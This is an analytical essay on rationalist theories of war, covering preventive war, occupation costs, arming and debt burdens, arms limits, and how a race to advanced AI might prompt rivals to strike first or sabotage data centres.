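Cheaper war can lead to more war through uncertainty about an opponent or through a change in the balance of power. Such a change can cause a war even when both sides know the odds and the costs exactly. B may fear the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, as German leaders did in 1914. If B attacks to avoid those terms, it starts a preventive war.

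### Powell's condition

Powell treats the prize as something that yields a benefit every period, such as a year's oil. Fighting destroys a fraction d of all future yields, and the winner keeps the rest for good. A would win a war with probability p in the first period and p + Δ from the second period on. In each period B makes an offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

If both sides are patient, so that one period hardly matters to them, B compares two shares of the prize:

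- Fighting now gives B (1 − p)(1 − d) on average.
- After A has grown, war is worth (p + Δ)(1 − d) to A. A will accept nothing less, so B can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

B fights if the first amount is larger. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is the rise in what A can get by fighting, and the right side is what peace saves. A can let B have everything that peace saves but can't credibly promise more, so bargaining fails when the left side is larger.

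With even odds and d = 0.10, for example, fighting now is worth 0.45 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.50 to 0.70, A will be able to insist on 0.63, leaving B with 0.37. Both would be better off splitting the prize equally and permanently than fighting now, but A wouldn't keep to that split once it was stronger.

A could also compensate B in advance by letting it have the whole prize in the first period. That makes little difference to a patient B, because the gain from one period doesn't make up for the losses in many later ones.

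Dividing d by 1 − d gives the smallest shift that makes B attack:

| Share of the prize that war destroys (d) | Threshold shift, d/(1 − d) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 |

If war destroys 30% of the prize, A's chance of winning has to rise by 43 percentage points to cause a war, but if war destroys only 1%, a rise of about one point is enough. Two fully informed sides can settle however little war destroys, as long as power is stable. If power is shifting, the share that war would destroy determines how large a shift they can go through without fighting.

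Governments sometimes think about war in these terms. Powell cites a November 1937 conference at which Hitler said that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he was determined to act by then. But Hitler wanted land in the east anyway, so the expected decline explains his timetable better than it explains his aims.

### Adding the cost of occupation

In the notation used for occupation costs, fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − k_B) − f_B to B. After the shift, A will accept no less than (p + Δ)(1 − k_A) − f_A. The same comparison as before shows that B fights if

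Δ(1 − k_A) > f_A + f_B + p·k_A + (1 − p)·k_B

The right side is W, the width of the bargaining range before the shift. The threshold shift is therefore

Δ* = W / (1 − k_A)

Powell's article doesn't contain this formula, but it follows from his model. If f_A and f_B are zero and both occupation costs equal d, the formula reduces to his d/(1 − d). The fighting costs have to be expressed as shares of everything the prize will ever yield, so a war that costs one year's oil has a small fighting cost if the wells will last fifty years.

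The third column of the table applies the formula to the running example when only conquest brings occupation costs. The last column shows the case where land costs k to govern whether A takes it by war or by treaty, which changes the threshold to (f_A + f_B)/(1 − k).

| Occupation cost k | Width W | Δ* if a deal avoids the occupation cost | Δ* if a deal doesn't avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.83 (out of reach) | 0.17 |
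| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A's chance of winning starts at 0.50, so it can rise by at most 0.50. At k = 0.40, even that rise wouldn't lead B to start a preventive war. Preventive war becomes possible once k falls below about 0.27, and at k = 0.05 a rise of 0.16 is enough.

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise by 0.20. When occupation is expensive (k = 0.40), fighting now is worth 0.25 to B, while waiting lets it keep up to 0.63. When the occupation cost falls to k = 0.05, fighting now is worth 0.425 and waiting at most 0.385, so B attacks rather than accept a shift it could have accepted at the higher cost.

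This result depends on how much of the occupation cost a treaty would avoid. In the last column, B is already willing to fight over a shift of 0.17 at k = 0.40, and making occupation free lowers that threshold only to 0.10. Cheap occupation therefore makes preventive war much more likely only where ceded land would have been much easier to govern than conquered land, or where B could have kept the land and paid A in goods.

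The rising side's occupation cost also matters more than the declining side's. If only A automates, so that k_A = 0.05 and k_B = 0.40, the threshold is 0.34. If only B automates, the threshold is 0.54, which can't be reached. The thresholds differ even though W is 0.325 in both cases, because A gains less from better odds when its occupation cost is high, so B has less to fear from A's growth.

The threshold depends on A's occupation cost after A has grown stronger, because B is worried about what A will be able to demand then. If B expects A to automate its garrisons within the same period, the threshold falls to 0.34 even if A's occupation cost is still 0.40 today.

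But an expected fall in A's occupation costs would lead B to launch a preventive war only if the odds were also about to shift. With the odds unchanged, the fall can raise A's value for war by at most p·k_A. That amount is already part of W, so it can't exceed the costs that peace avoids.

### Power that shifts slowly

Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. Most countries gain on their rivals over years or decades, and a slow rise might seem safe if no single year's gain reached the threshold.

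A gradual rise in A's power can still lead to war, because B can see where the rise will end. In Colin Krainin's 2017 model, long-run shifts cause preventive war even though each step is small. Extending the calculation above to several years gives the same result. Suppose both sides discount the future by 5% a year, and A lets B have the whole prize until A's power stops growing, which is the most A could do to keep B from attacking. The table shows how much A's chance of winning must rise in total before B attacks anyway.

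| Time A takes to grow | k = 0.20 | k = 0.05 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | out of reach | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10 years | out of reach | out of reach | 0.47 |

Slower growth helps, because B enjoys the prize for longer and discounts what comes later. But at k = 0, B still attacks at the start when the total rise is 0.26 over five years. That is about 0.05 a year, well below the one-year threshold of 0.13, so comparing each year's change with the threshold would wrongly predict peace.

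These thresholds are also too high for most real cases, since few rising powers would give up everything they wanted for five years.

### When choosing peace shifts power

In the examples so far, A grows stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargaining. But deciding not to fight can itself change the balance of power.

One example is a first-strike advantage. Suppose A wins with probability p + s if it attacks first and p − s if B does. By bargaining, A gives B the chance to strike, so A's prospects fall by 2s. If both sides have the same occupation cost k, no division of the prize is safe from attack when

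2s(1 − k) > W

This is the same condition as for preventive war, with 2s in place of Δ. For it to hold at k = 0.40, A would have to win 92% of the time when it struck first and only 8% when B did. At k = 0.05, the chances need only be 58% and 42%, and when occupation is free, 55% and 45%. Powell points out that both sides would still prefer many divisions to war. But like Fearon's gunslingers, they can't promise not to strike first.

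A concession can also shift power if the land itself has military value. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models a dispute in which A takes some territory in each round, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war. The more A already holds, the better its odds in the next round. Fearon proves that B doesn't fight at once, even though every concession leads to another demand, provided that a little more land brings only a little more power. A takes little enough each time that B would rather give it up than fight, a method known as salami tactics.

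Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the land, both sides value each round at 90% of the one before, and war would cost B as much as the whole territory yields in one round. Under Fearon's formula, A then takes 1% of the territory each round. If B starts with half, it loses all its land after 50 rounds without a war. If the land had no military value, A would take 10% in the first round and nothing after that. B therefore resists harder when land confers power, but it may still lose everything.

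Lower war costs slow this process. If B's cost of war falls by four fifths, each slice shrinks from 1% to 0.2%, because B becomes willing to fight over a smaller loss. The outcome depends on how much power the land brings. If a small gain in land near an even split greatly improves a side's odds of winning, the side that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all its territory. If the gain improves those odds only slightly, the two sides approach a stable and roughly equal division.

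Gaining a river crossing or a range of hills, such as the Golan Heights, may instead increase a side's power suddenly. Fearon finds that any such jump can cause a war if the sides are patient and A would rather fight than live with what it has. Powell attributes this result to Fearon's treatment of the costs of war as a one-off sum, which for patient sides is small compared with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction d of that stream, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war, the same threshold as before.

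According to Powell's appendix, the larger threshold applies only when the side that has to give up land also makes the offers, because that side then gets some of the savings from peace and would lose them by fighting. If the side demanding land makes the offers, it takes all of those savings. Its opponent is then no better off than it would be at war, so a jump in power of any size can make the opponent fight.

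Including occupation costs makes the larger threshold Δ*. At k = 0.40, the side asked to give up a hill would never find it worth a war. At k = 0.05, that side would fight if losing the hill lowered its chance of winning from 0.50 to below 0.34.

Peace can also shift power within a country. Suppose A's leader has a 50% chance of staying in office after a deal but a 90% chance after winning a war, and whoever governs must give the opposition a fifth of what the country has. If A and B are equally likely to win and war would destroy less than about 19% of the prize, Powell's formula for this case implies that there is no deal that both the leader and B prefer to war. The leader would fight because war offers a larger expected share of a smaller total. If war didn't improve the leader's chances of staying in power, there would always be a deal that both preferred.

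### Evidence from the laboratory and from trade

Preventive wars are hard to identify in historical data. If B attacks and wins, A's expected growth never happens, so the records may show no shift in power.

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the shift in power. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek separated the effects of a commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports the logic of Powell's argument, though players in a laboratory don't have to estimate how fast a rival is growing or what a war would cost.

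*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) applies the argument to trade between the United States and China. In its model, the rising side can keep barriers that shrink the shared market, which is wasteful but also gives the declining side less to win. The "war" may be a trade war fought with tariffs and sanctions.

In an example with invented numbers, the market is worth 1 per round and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so all the rounds together are worth 10. B's chance of winning a trade war is about to fall from 0.50 to 0.44, and fighting one would cost B 0.2.

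| | Market fully open | Barriers cut the market by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| B's value for war now | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| The most B can get by waiting | 4.78 | 4.68 |

B attacks if the market is open but waits if there are barriers, because in the model a war would make the barriers permanent, while peace lets A remove them after the shift. Liu and Wen concede that this assumption may seem too strong, but they find that their results hold as long as war makes open trade much less likely.

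Barriers work like a high occupation cost for the declining side, since both reduce what it would gain by winning. In the running example, if k_A is 0.05, increasing k_B from 0.05 to 0.40 raises the threshold from 0.16 to 0.34. A rising country could therefore protect itself by becoming hard to exploit, but automated occupation would weaken that protection.

Liu and Wen argue that trade barriers helped keep the peace until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that freer trade then raised the stakes and sped up China's rise, which led to the American tariffs of 2018. The case fits the model, but it isn't a strong test. Liu and Wen also say that Washington no longer needed China against the Soviet Union and had lost hope that China would become democratic, and either change could have contributed. The tariffs also came 17 years after China joined, when much of the shift in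 power had already taken place, whereas in the model the declining side attacks before the shift.

### Would rivals attack a leader in AI?

Power might shift unusually far and fast if one country developed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before its rivals did. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares such a country to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that rivals might act while they still can. It describes a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states don't attempt to gain dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

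Burdette and Demelash examine what would make preventive attacks likely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict range from this work at the low extreme to the work on MAIM at the high extreme.

The later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match people at most mental work. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study finds the danger of preventive attack greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from developing it first. In the model's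 terms, B must expect a large Δ that arrives quickly and lasts.

A temporary lead isn't necessarily safer, though, because it gives the leader a reason to attack before the lead ends. Suppose AI makes A certain to win any war, but B will catch up and restore even odds. At k = 0.05, war during its lead is worth 0.90 to A, while bargaining afterwards would bring it at most 0.575, so A attacks. At k = 0.40, war is worth only 0.55, and A could get up to 0.75 by waiting. High occupation costs would thus protect B while it caught up.

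B may also doubt that the shift will happen. Patell and Guest note that a rival might not be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States is on course to get it. If B cares only about its average share, its decision depends on the expected rise in A's chance of winning. Suppose AI would raise that chance from 0.50 to 1. At k = 0.20, B attacks only if it thinks this rise is more than 75% likely. The threshold falls to 32% at k = 0.05 and to 20% when occupation is free.

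Nuclear weapons change these numbers a great deal. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Even a country with a huge economic and military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have much less reason to fear that lead. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival will soon be safe from retaliation could prompt an attack even if such safety is impossible.

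Suppose B is certain that A will soon be able to win any war and avoid retaliation. Suppose also that everything the two countries have is at stake, and that a nuclear war now would be as bad for B as losing all of it. In the running example, B still prefers to attack now if the risk of nuclear war is below 32.5% at k = 0.05, or below 10% at k = 0.20. At k = 0.40, it prefers to wait even if there is no nuclear risk, because A would have to leave it a large share in any deal. These figures are alarming, but they apply only if B is certain that A will gain a capability Fearon considers out of reach.

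### Sabotage and air strikes

B could also avoid the costs of occupation by attacking A's data centres without trying to conquer any territory. This might set A's AI programme back by a few years. According to *Against racing to AGI*, such attacks might slow AI progress but probably could not halt it permanently.

Delay is worth much less than victory. With a 5% discount rate, postponing a loss for three years reduces its present value to B by about 14%. If B would lose half the prize through A's growth, the delay is worth about 0.07 of the prize. If A's occupation cost were 0.40, B would lose only 0.30, and the delay would be worth about 0.04. Lower occupation costs therefore make sabotage more attractive too, but by less than they do conquest. A cyberattack with a cost to B of 0.01 would be worthwhile in both cases, but an air campaign that risked a major war probably would not be.

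*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Some American analysts already discuss such strikes. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a paper by Jacob Stokes, who wants the United States to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough in AGI and plan for options including strikes on Chinese data centres. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). Data centres have already been attacked in a conventional conflict, when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

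A government would also have to know when to strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues against MAIM that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. In the model, B knows Δ and when it will arrive. If B can't tell whether A is three years or three months from a breakthrough, it may strike too early or wait until A can already defend itself.

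Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also expect that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A faster race would give rivals less time to misjudge each other, but it could also lead to a war that a slower race would avoid. In the table of slow shifts, if occupation is free, a rise of 0.20 in A's chance of winning leads to war when it takes one year but not when it takes five.

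*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists the conditions under which a country could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals would have to be unaware of the stakes or of the project, or believe that they could win the race. Secrecy is unlikely at the scale required. The last condition may hold for now between the United States and China, and a side that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which could mean that it doesn't expect to lose much by coming second. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS, the first premise for a Chinese attack is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.

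On balance, the sceptics seem right that a deliberate preventive war over AI is unlikely. B would have to be confident of a large shift in power, see it coming in time, and accept a considerable risk of nuclear war. Covert sabotage requires much less, and could lead to a war that neither side had planned.

The side that is falling behind can also make itself less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever develops AGI first. If such measures cut the expected rise in A's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.12, B would no longer have a reason to attack at k = 0.05. B would still have a reason if occupation were free, because the threshold for attacking would then be 0.10.

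## When guarding the peace costs more than winning a war

States have to pay for resilience every year, just as they pay for the forces that deter an ordinary attack. So far, the model has not included any cost of keeping the peace. Powell adds one at the end of his article and shows that two sides may then fight even if both know the odds and the costs and neither is growing stronger.

In this model, two states divide their incomes between consumption and arms in every period. A state that attacks and wins takes over its rival's income and no longer needs to arm, so it can consume whatever the war has left. If both are patient, at least one prefers war when

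d < m + (1 − d) × g

Here d is the share of the two states' joint income that war permanently destroys, and m is the share they spend together on arms. The last term, g, is the advantage of attacking, which is one state's chance of winning if it arms for war and strikes, minus its chance if the other state does so. Even if g is zero, both states together do better by fighting when d is less than m. If arms take 7% of their joint income every year and a war would permanently destroy 5% of it, fighting saves them 2% of that income a year.

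President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. To deter the Soviet Union, he wrote, the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict the greater loss. If this continued indefinitely, the cost would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial government. The United States might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. As Powell points out, Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about its cost. The United States never started that war, so the letter is evidence only that a president took the argument seriously. In the passage Powell quotes, Eisenhower doesn't discuss how to keep a defeated Soviet Union from rearming.

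### Arming and the bargaining range

Let m_A and m_B be what A and B must spend to deter each other for as long as peace lasts, as shares of the prize, and let m be their sum. Suppose that a war ends this spending whoever wins, because the loser can never fight again. A deal is then worth x − m_A to A and 1 − x − m_B to B, while their war values stay the same. The bargaining range becomes

p − f_A − p·k_A + m_A < x < p + f_B + (1 − p)·k_B − m_B

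and its width is W − m. Powell doesn't include occupation costs, but this follows from adding his arming costs to the formula for W. The range disappears when the arming costs that victory would save exceed W.

The table uses the running example, with each side spending 0.06 on arms, so that m is 0.12.

| Occupation cost k | W | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width after arming costs |
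|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | none |

With the same arms budget, there is plenty of room for a deal at k = 0.40 but none once k falls below 0.02. At k = 0, no division of the prize satisfies both sides as long as they have to keep arming, even if they trust each other to respect the border.

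At k = 0.05 a bargaining range still exists, but it is very narrow. If A is unsure of the odds by 0.20, the chance of war rises from 25% to 85%, because W − m replaces W in the earlier formula. The power shift needed to cause a preventive war falls from 0.16 to 0.03. A first-strike advantage would also cause war if each side won about 52% of the time when it attacked and 48% when the other did, compared with 58% and 42% without arming costs.

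### Victory has to last

A war saves these costs only if the loser can't recover. If occupation is free, victory has to save more than 0.10 of the 0.12 to eliminate the bargaining range. A one in five chance that the loser would recover and the arms race would resume at once would reduce the expected saving to 0.096, and a deal would still be possible.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that most wars don't end with one side eliminated. They are objecting to the idea that shifting power causes war, but the objection applies at least as well to the idea that the cost of arming does. If two sides fight because they can't trust each other, they should be able to stop only when the fighting has removed the reason for distrust. Eliminating the opponent would remove it, but of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 (64%) ended short of total military victory. The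 other 36% is not negligible, though it includes wars whose losers could no longer keep fighting but might have rebuilt their armies later.

High occupation costs may partly explain why some victories are limited. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a winner can withdraw after imposing terms worth 70% of it, but must then keep spending 0.06 on arms because the loser will rearm. Withdrawal is worth 0.64 and permanent occupation is worth 1 − k, where k is the cost of occupation, so the winner stays only if k is below 0.36. At k = 0.40 it withdraws, and the arms race continues. Lower occupation costs therefore reduce the cost of war and also turn some limited victories into permanent ones, which save the cost of arming. If occupation costs fall, the past record may then be a poor guide to how wars would end.

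Leventoğlu and Slantchev also explain how a war can end before either side collapses. In a draft of the same article (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006), they work through an example in which two sides, each with 30 units of resources, dispute a prize worth 12, so 72 units are at stake. Each side loses one unit in every battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of making one side collapse, in which case the other takes everything. A side that attacks by surprise can't collapse in that battle. Before each battle, the sides can agree to divide everything and stop fighting.

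After 11 battles, 50 units remain, and an equal split would give each side 25. But a surprise attack right after the split is worth more:

0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3

The attacker has an 18% chance of taking the 48 units that survive the battle, and if the attack fails, both sides will settle for 24 each. After 12 battles, attacking becomes worth slightly less than the 24 units each side gets by stopping, because if the attack fails then, the sides can't make peace again until they have fought seven battles, counting the surprise attack.

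Peace therefore depends on a credible threat of a long war. Each side would like to threaten to fight to the finish, but both know they would settle at the next chance, so the threat isn't credible. The war solves this problem by destroying what they are fighting over. Both end up worse off than if they had conceded the whole prize at the start, since each had 30 units of its own and now has 24.

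In this example, though, both sides survive all 12 battles only about 9% of the time (0.82^12). In the other 91%, one side collapses first. A negotiated end is possible in the model, but with these numbers total victories would be far more common than in the historical record.

The winner in this model also takes over the loser's resources without using any of them up, so k is already zero. If the prize is gone and each side has seven units left, a surprise attack leaves both with six after the battle. Attacking is worth 0.18 × 12 + 0.82 × 6 = 7.08, just more than the seven units the attacker already has. If holding the loser's resources used up 40% of them, attacking would be worth only 6.65, and the two sides would make peace at once. By the same arithmetic, they could make peace with as many as ten units each, compared with six when k is zero. Battles that use up fewer resources also make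 peace harder, because each side can fight more of them. Starting with 35 units instead of 30 adds five battles before the first chance of peace.

### What the world has paid for arms

In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton estimate that from 1960 to 2008 arming cost the world about three times as much as war did. They measure the cost of arming by adding up national military budgets, which leaves out some costs, such as what conscripts could have earned in civilian jobs.

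The cost of war is harder to measure. Coe and Dalton start with battle deaths and value each life at 150 times income per person in the victim's country, which is roughly what people's choices about risky jobs and safer products imply. They then multiply this by a factor that covers all other costs, including injuries, civilian deaths and destroyed buildings. Detailed studies put the total cost at about 10 times the value of the battle deaths for Iraq in its war with Iran, and 34 times for the United States in Iraq. Coe and Dalton use these cases to estimate the factor for other countries based on their incomes. They think the estimates are too high, because all the countries in their reference cases had unusually advanced armies for their level of income.

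If the factor rises linearly with income, arming cost 2.95 to 3.49 times as much as war. A stricter method applies the American factor to every country richer than Iraq, which lowers the ratio to about 2. The ratio falls further, to between 1.09 and 1.23, if 40% of military spending in limited wars and all of it in wars for survival also count as a cost of war instead of a cost of arming.

Coe and Dalton call the finding tentative. Their draft relies on four reference cases, and they had not finished the calculations for two of them. They report that under the stricter method, the conclusion would hold even if both reference factors were nearly four times too low. But this is inconsistent with a ratio of about 2, which doubling both factors would reverse. The period also leaves out both world wars, and a single war between great powers could cost more than decades of arming.

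Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't mean that any two rivals would save money by fighting. War cost the world relatively little in this period partly because it was rare, and arming may have helped keep it rare. Two rivals need to compare their arms budgets with the cost of the war those arms prevent. According to Coe and Dalton, the world spends a little over 2% of its income on its militaries. If two equal powers spent 2% of their joint income on deterring each other, and everything they had was at stake, m would be 0.02, and the range would still be 0.08 wide even if occupation were free.

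The mechanism is more plausible when a large state, A, guards against a small one, B, because the arms budget may be large compared with what B is worth. But then only A's victory ends the arms race. If B wins, it merely survives and both states keep arming, so the expected saving is p × m, where p is A's chance of winning. With m = 0.12, the saving is 0.06 at even odds, too little to prevent a deal. At p = 0.9, it is 0.108, which exceeds the 0.10 cost of fighting, and the bargaining range disappears at k_A = 0.

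Coe argues that peace can cost both sides more than war. He thinks the costs of arming made this true for the United States and Iraq, and that this explains the Iraq War of 2003. He also attributes the civil conflicts inside Iraq after the Gulf War to the costs of sanctions, and the American War of Independence to the costs of extracting tribute.

Iraq also shows how much the argument depends on occupation costs. Suppose containing Iraq had cost $15 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration. If the invasion cost $51 billion and holding the country cost nothing, war would have paid for itself in less than four years. But American war funding for Iraq averaged about $91 billion a year from 2004 to 2011, about six times the assumed cost of containment. A government that left out the cost of occupation, as Lake says the theory does, could easily have concluded that war was cheaper.

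### When arming keeps the peace

Arms can also prevent wars that would otherwise happen. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time in each period, see each other's choices and then decide whether to attack. The first version of the model excludes bargaining. If war is expensive enough, neither country arms and neither attacks. If it is cheap enough, there is an outcome in which both arm heavily and go to war immediately, even though they are evenly matched, to avoid paying for arms in future. This is partly a coordination problem, since each arms heavily because it expects the other to.

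In one of their examples, the winner can use only part of what the loser produces. The unusable part works like an occupation cost. The first row of the table gives their numbers, and the other rows show what their formulas give for the values of k in the running example. War costs are per side, as a share of one period's income.

| Occupation cost k | Immediate war is possible if war costs at most | Peace without arms is possible if war costs at least |
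|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Cheaper occupation makes immediate war possible even when fighting costs are much higher, and it makes unarmed peace harder to keep. The exact numbers mean little, because in the example the next period counts only half as much as the current one and countries spend more than a third of their income on arms.

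Between the two thresholds, there is some chance of war in each period. Some countries arm lightly and risk an attack (doves), some arm heavily and attack the doves (hawks), and some choose a middle level that is no use for attacking but is enough to stop a hawk. The last group has to exist because otherwise being a hawk would be so advantageous that no country would remain a dove.

In a version with just these three levels, letting the winner keep more of the loser's wealth, and the loser correspondingly less, makes war less likely because more countries arm for deterrence. So in this middle range, cheaper conquest could mean more arms and fewer wars. But this result assumes that the total left after a war stays the same, and cheaper occupation would increase it.

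Cheaper weapons would not lower m in the example behind the table, because a country's chance of winning depends only on how its arms compare with its rival's. If the price of weapons halved for both countries, each would buy twice as many and spend the same amount. Cheaper occupation would increase arms spending, from 40% of income at k = 0.40 to 49% at k = 0.05, because there would be more to win and lose. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes a similar feedback loop, in which a state that arms to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to itself, which gives its rival more reason to arm. In the running example at k = 0.05, arming costs would only have to rise from 0.12 to 0.15 to close the bargaining range.

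### Debts that defeat would cancel

States often borrow to pay for arms, and this can remove the bargaining range in another way. In *Borrowed Power*, Slantchev (2012) assumes that a government repays its debts if it wins or stays at peace, but not if it loses. The Bolsheviks repudiated £3.4 billion of Russian debt after taking power and leaving the First World War, and the US Constitution forbids repayment of the Confederacy's debts.

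In a peace deal, A has to receive enough to repay everything it owes. In a war it expects to repay only if it wins. If A owes D_A and B owes D_B, the range narrows by the debt they would expect to cancel through defeat:

(1 − p)·D_A + p·D_B

If each owes 0.12 of the prize and the odds are even, this comes to 0.12. As with the arming costs, a deal is still possible at W = 0.15 but not at W = 0.10.

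Slantchev shows that the two sides, who choose how much to borrow, may knowingly borrow so much that they cannot reach a peaceful settlement. In one example, war destroys an eighth of the prize, both sides have few resources of their own, and one is twice as efficient at turning money into military strength. Both borrow, and war is the only outcome. If both are rich enough to arm without loans, neither borrows and they settle. Slantchev thinks the model may apply best to wars already under way. During the First World War, Germany paid for most of its deficit by borrowing and planned to make its defeated enemies cover the debt, so it needed better terms than they would grant unless they were beaten.

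War doesn't save resources here, because the lenders lose what the borrower keeps. In the example with debts of 0.12 each, lenders are owed 0.24 in total and expect to recover 0.12 if there is a war. If they cut each debt to just under 0.10, a deal becomes possible even if occupation costs nothing, and they recover almost 0.20. Slantchev's model doesn't include this option. In practice, thousands of bondholders might struggle to agree on a cut while each hoped the others would bear the loss.

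### Limiting arms instead

The obvious reply to the arming argument is that both sides could spend less on arms. In the running example with free occupation, cutting m by about a sixth, from 0.12 to just under 0.10, would make a deal possible again. If both sides halved their arms and spent 0.02 on inspections, their total cost would be 0.08 and the bargaining range would be 0.02 wide. Coe and Dalton argue that two sides can in principle always reduce their forces together without changing the balance between them.

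Slantchev agrees that war would save nothing if both sides could agree to disarm. But once one side has disarmed, the other may be tempted to arm and attack. In Fearon's model, a "war constraint" limits how far states can reduce their arms, because below a certain level attacking becomes worthwhile.

Some past agreements have worked. Coe and Dalton note that states generally kept to the interwar naval treaties in peacetime, though all of them abandoned the limits in the Second World War. States have generally obeyed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty even while at war. But recent research has focused on weapons of mass destruction, space and cyberspace, and hardly anyone has examined how to monitor broad limits on conventional forces. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that they make an attack easier. Coe and Dalton say it is unclear whether better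 sensors and spying have made that balance easier to strike.

The ability to make deals doesn't by itself reduce arming. In Jackson and Morelli's model, adding some chance of a binding settlement after countries have armed leads to fewer wars overall, but more countries arm heavily so that they can demand payment. War also becomes more likely when no settlement is available, and countries are on average no better off. To save the cost of deterrence, an agreement therefore has to limit the arms themselves.

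Lower occupation costs also make such an agreement harder to inspect. Suppose A and B split the prize equally and halve their arms, so that each spends 0.03. If A can secretly rearm at little cost, it will attack once its chance of winning rises far enough above one half. At k = 0.40 the chance must rise by 37 percentage points, which would be difficult to hide. It must rise by only about 5 points at k = 0.05, and by 2 when occupation is free. If the same robots can work in a warehouse or patrol a captured city, inspectors would also have to judge what each side could do with its civilian machines.

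## Whether a stronger side can promise not to conquer

Arms limits help most when each side could still defend itself. Suppose A has grown so strong that it would certainly win a war (p = 1). B still has some protection, because conquest is costly for A. War is worth 1 − k_A − f_A to A, so A gains nothing by attacking as long as B holds no more than k_A + f_A. In the running example, this guaranteed share is 45% of the prize at k = 0.40, 10% at k = 0.05 and 5% when occupation is free.

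Powell's model contains a similar result. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the share that B can keep by conceding enough to A to avert war falls to d as A's victory becomes certain.

B can count on its share only if A is able to back down. In Fearon's one-demand game, a refusal always means war, so B would give up everything if it were sure to lose. A real government can decide not to fight after its demand is refused. At k = 0.40, conquering B is worth 0.55 to A, no more than A gets by leaving B with 0.45, so B can refuse to accept less.

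The share also depends on ceded land being cheaper to govern than conquered land. If governing the land costs A 40% of its value whether B cedes it or A conquers it, the guarantee is only about 8%, unless B keeps the land and pays A in goods.

Where the guarantee exists, it doesn't depend on A's goodwill, because a more aggressive government in A would face the same costs. Once machines lower the cost of occupation, B can keep more than about a tenth of the prize only if A chooses not to take something it could profitably take.

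### Why B might not believe a promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to threaten another country's survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way over other states indefinitely. They aren't sure that such an advantage is possible, but rivals might attack for fear of it. A preventive war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm even if it won, so it has its own reasons to reassure rivals. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

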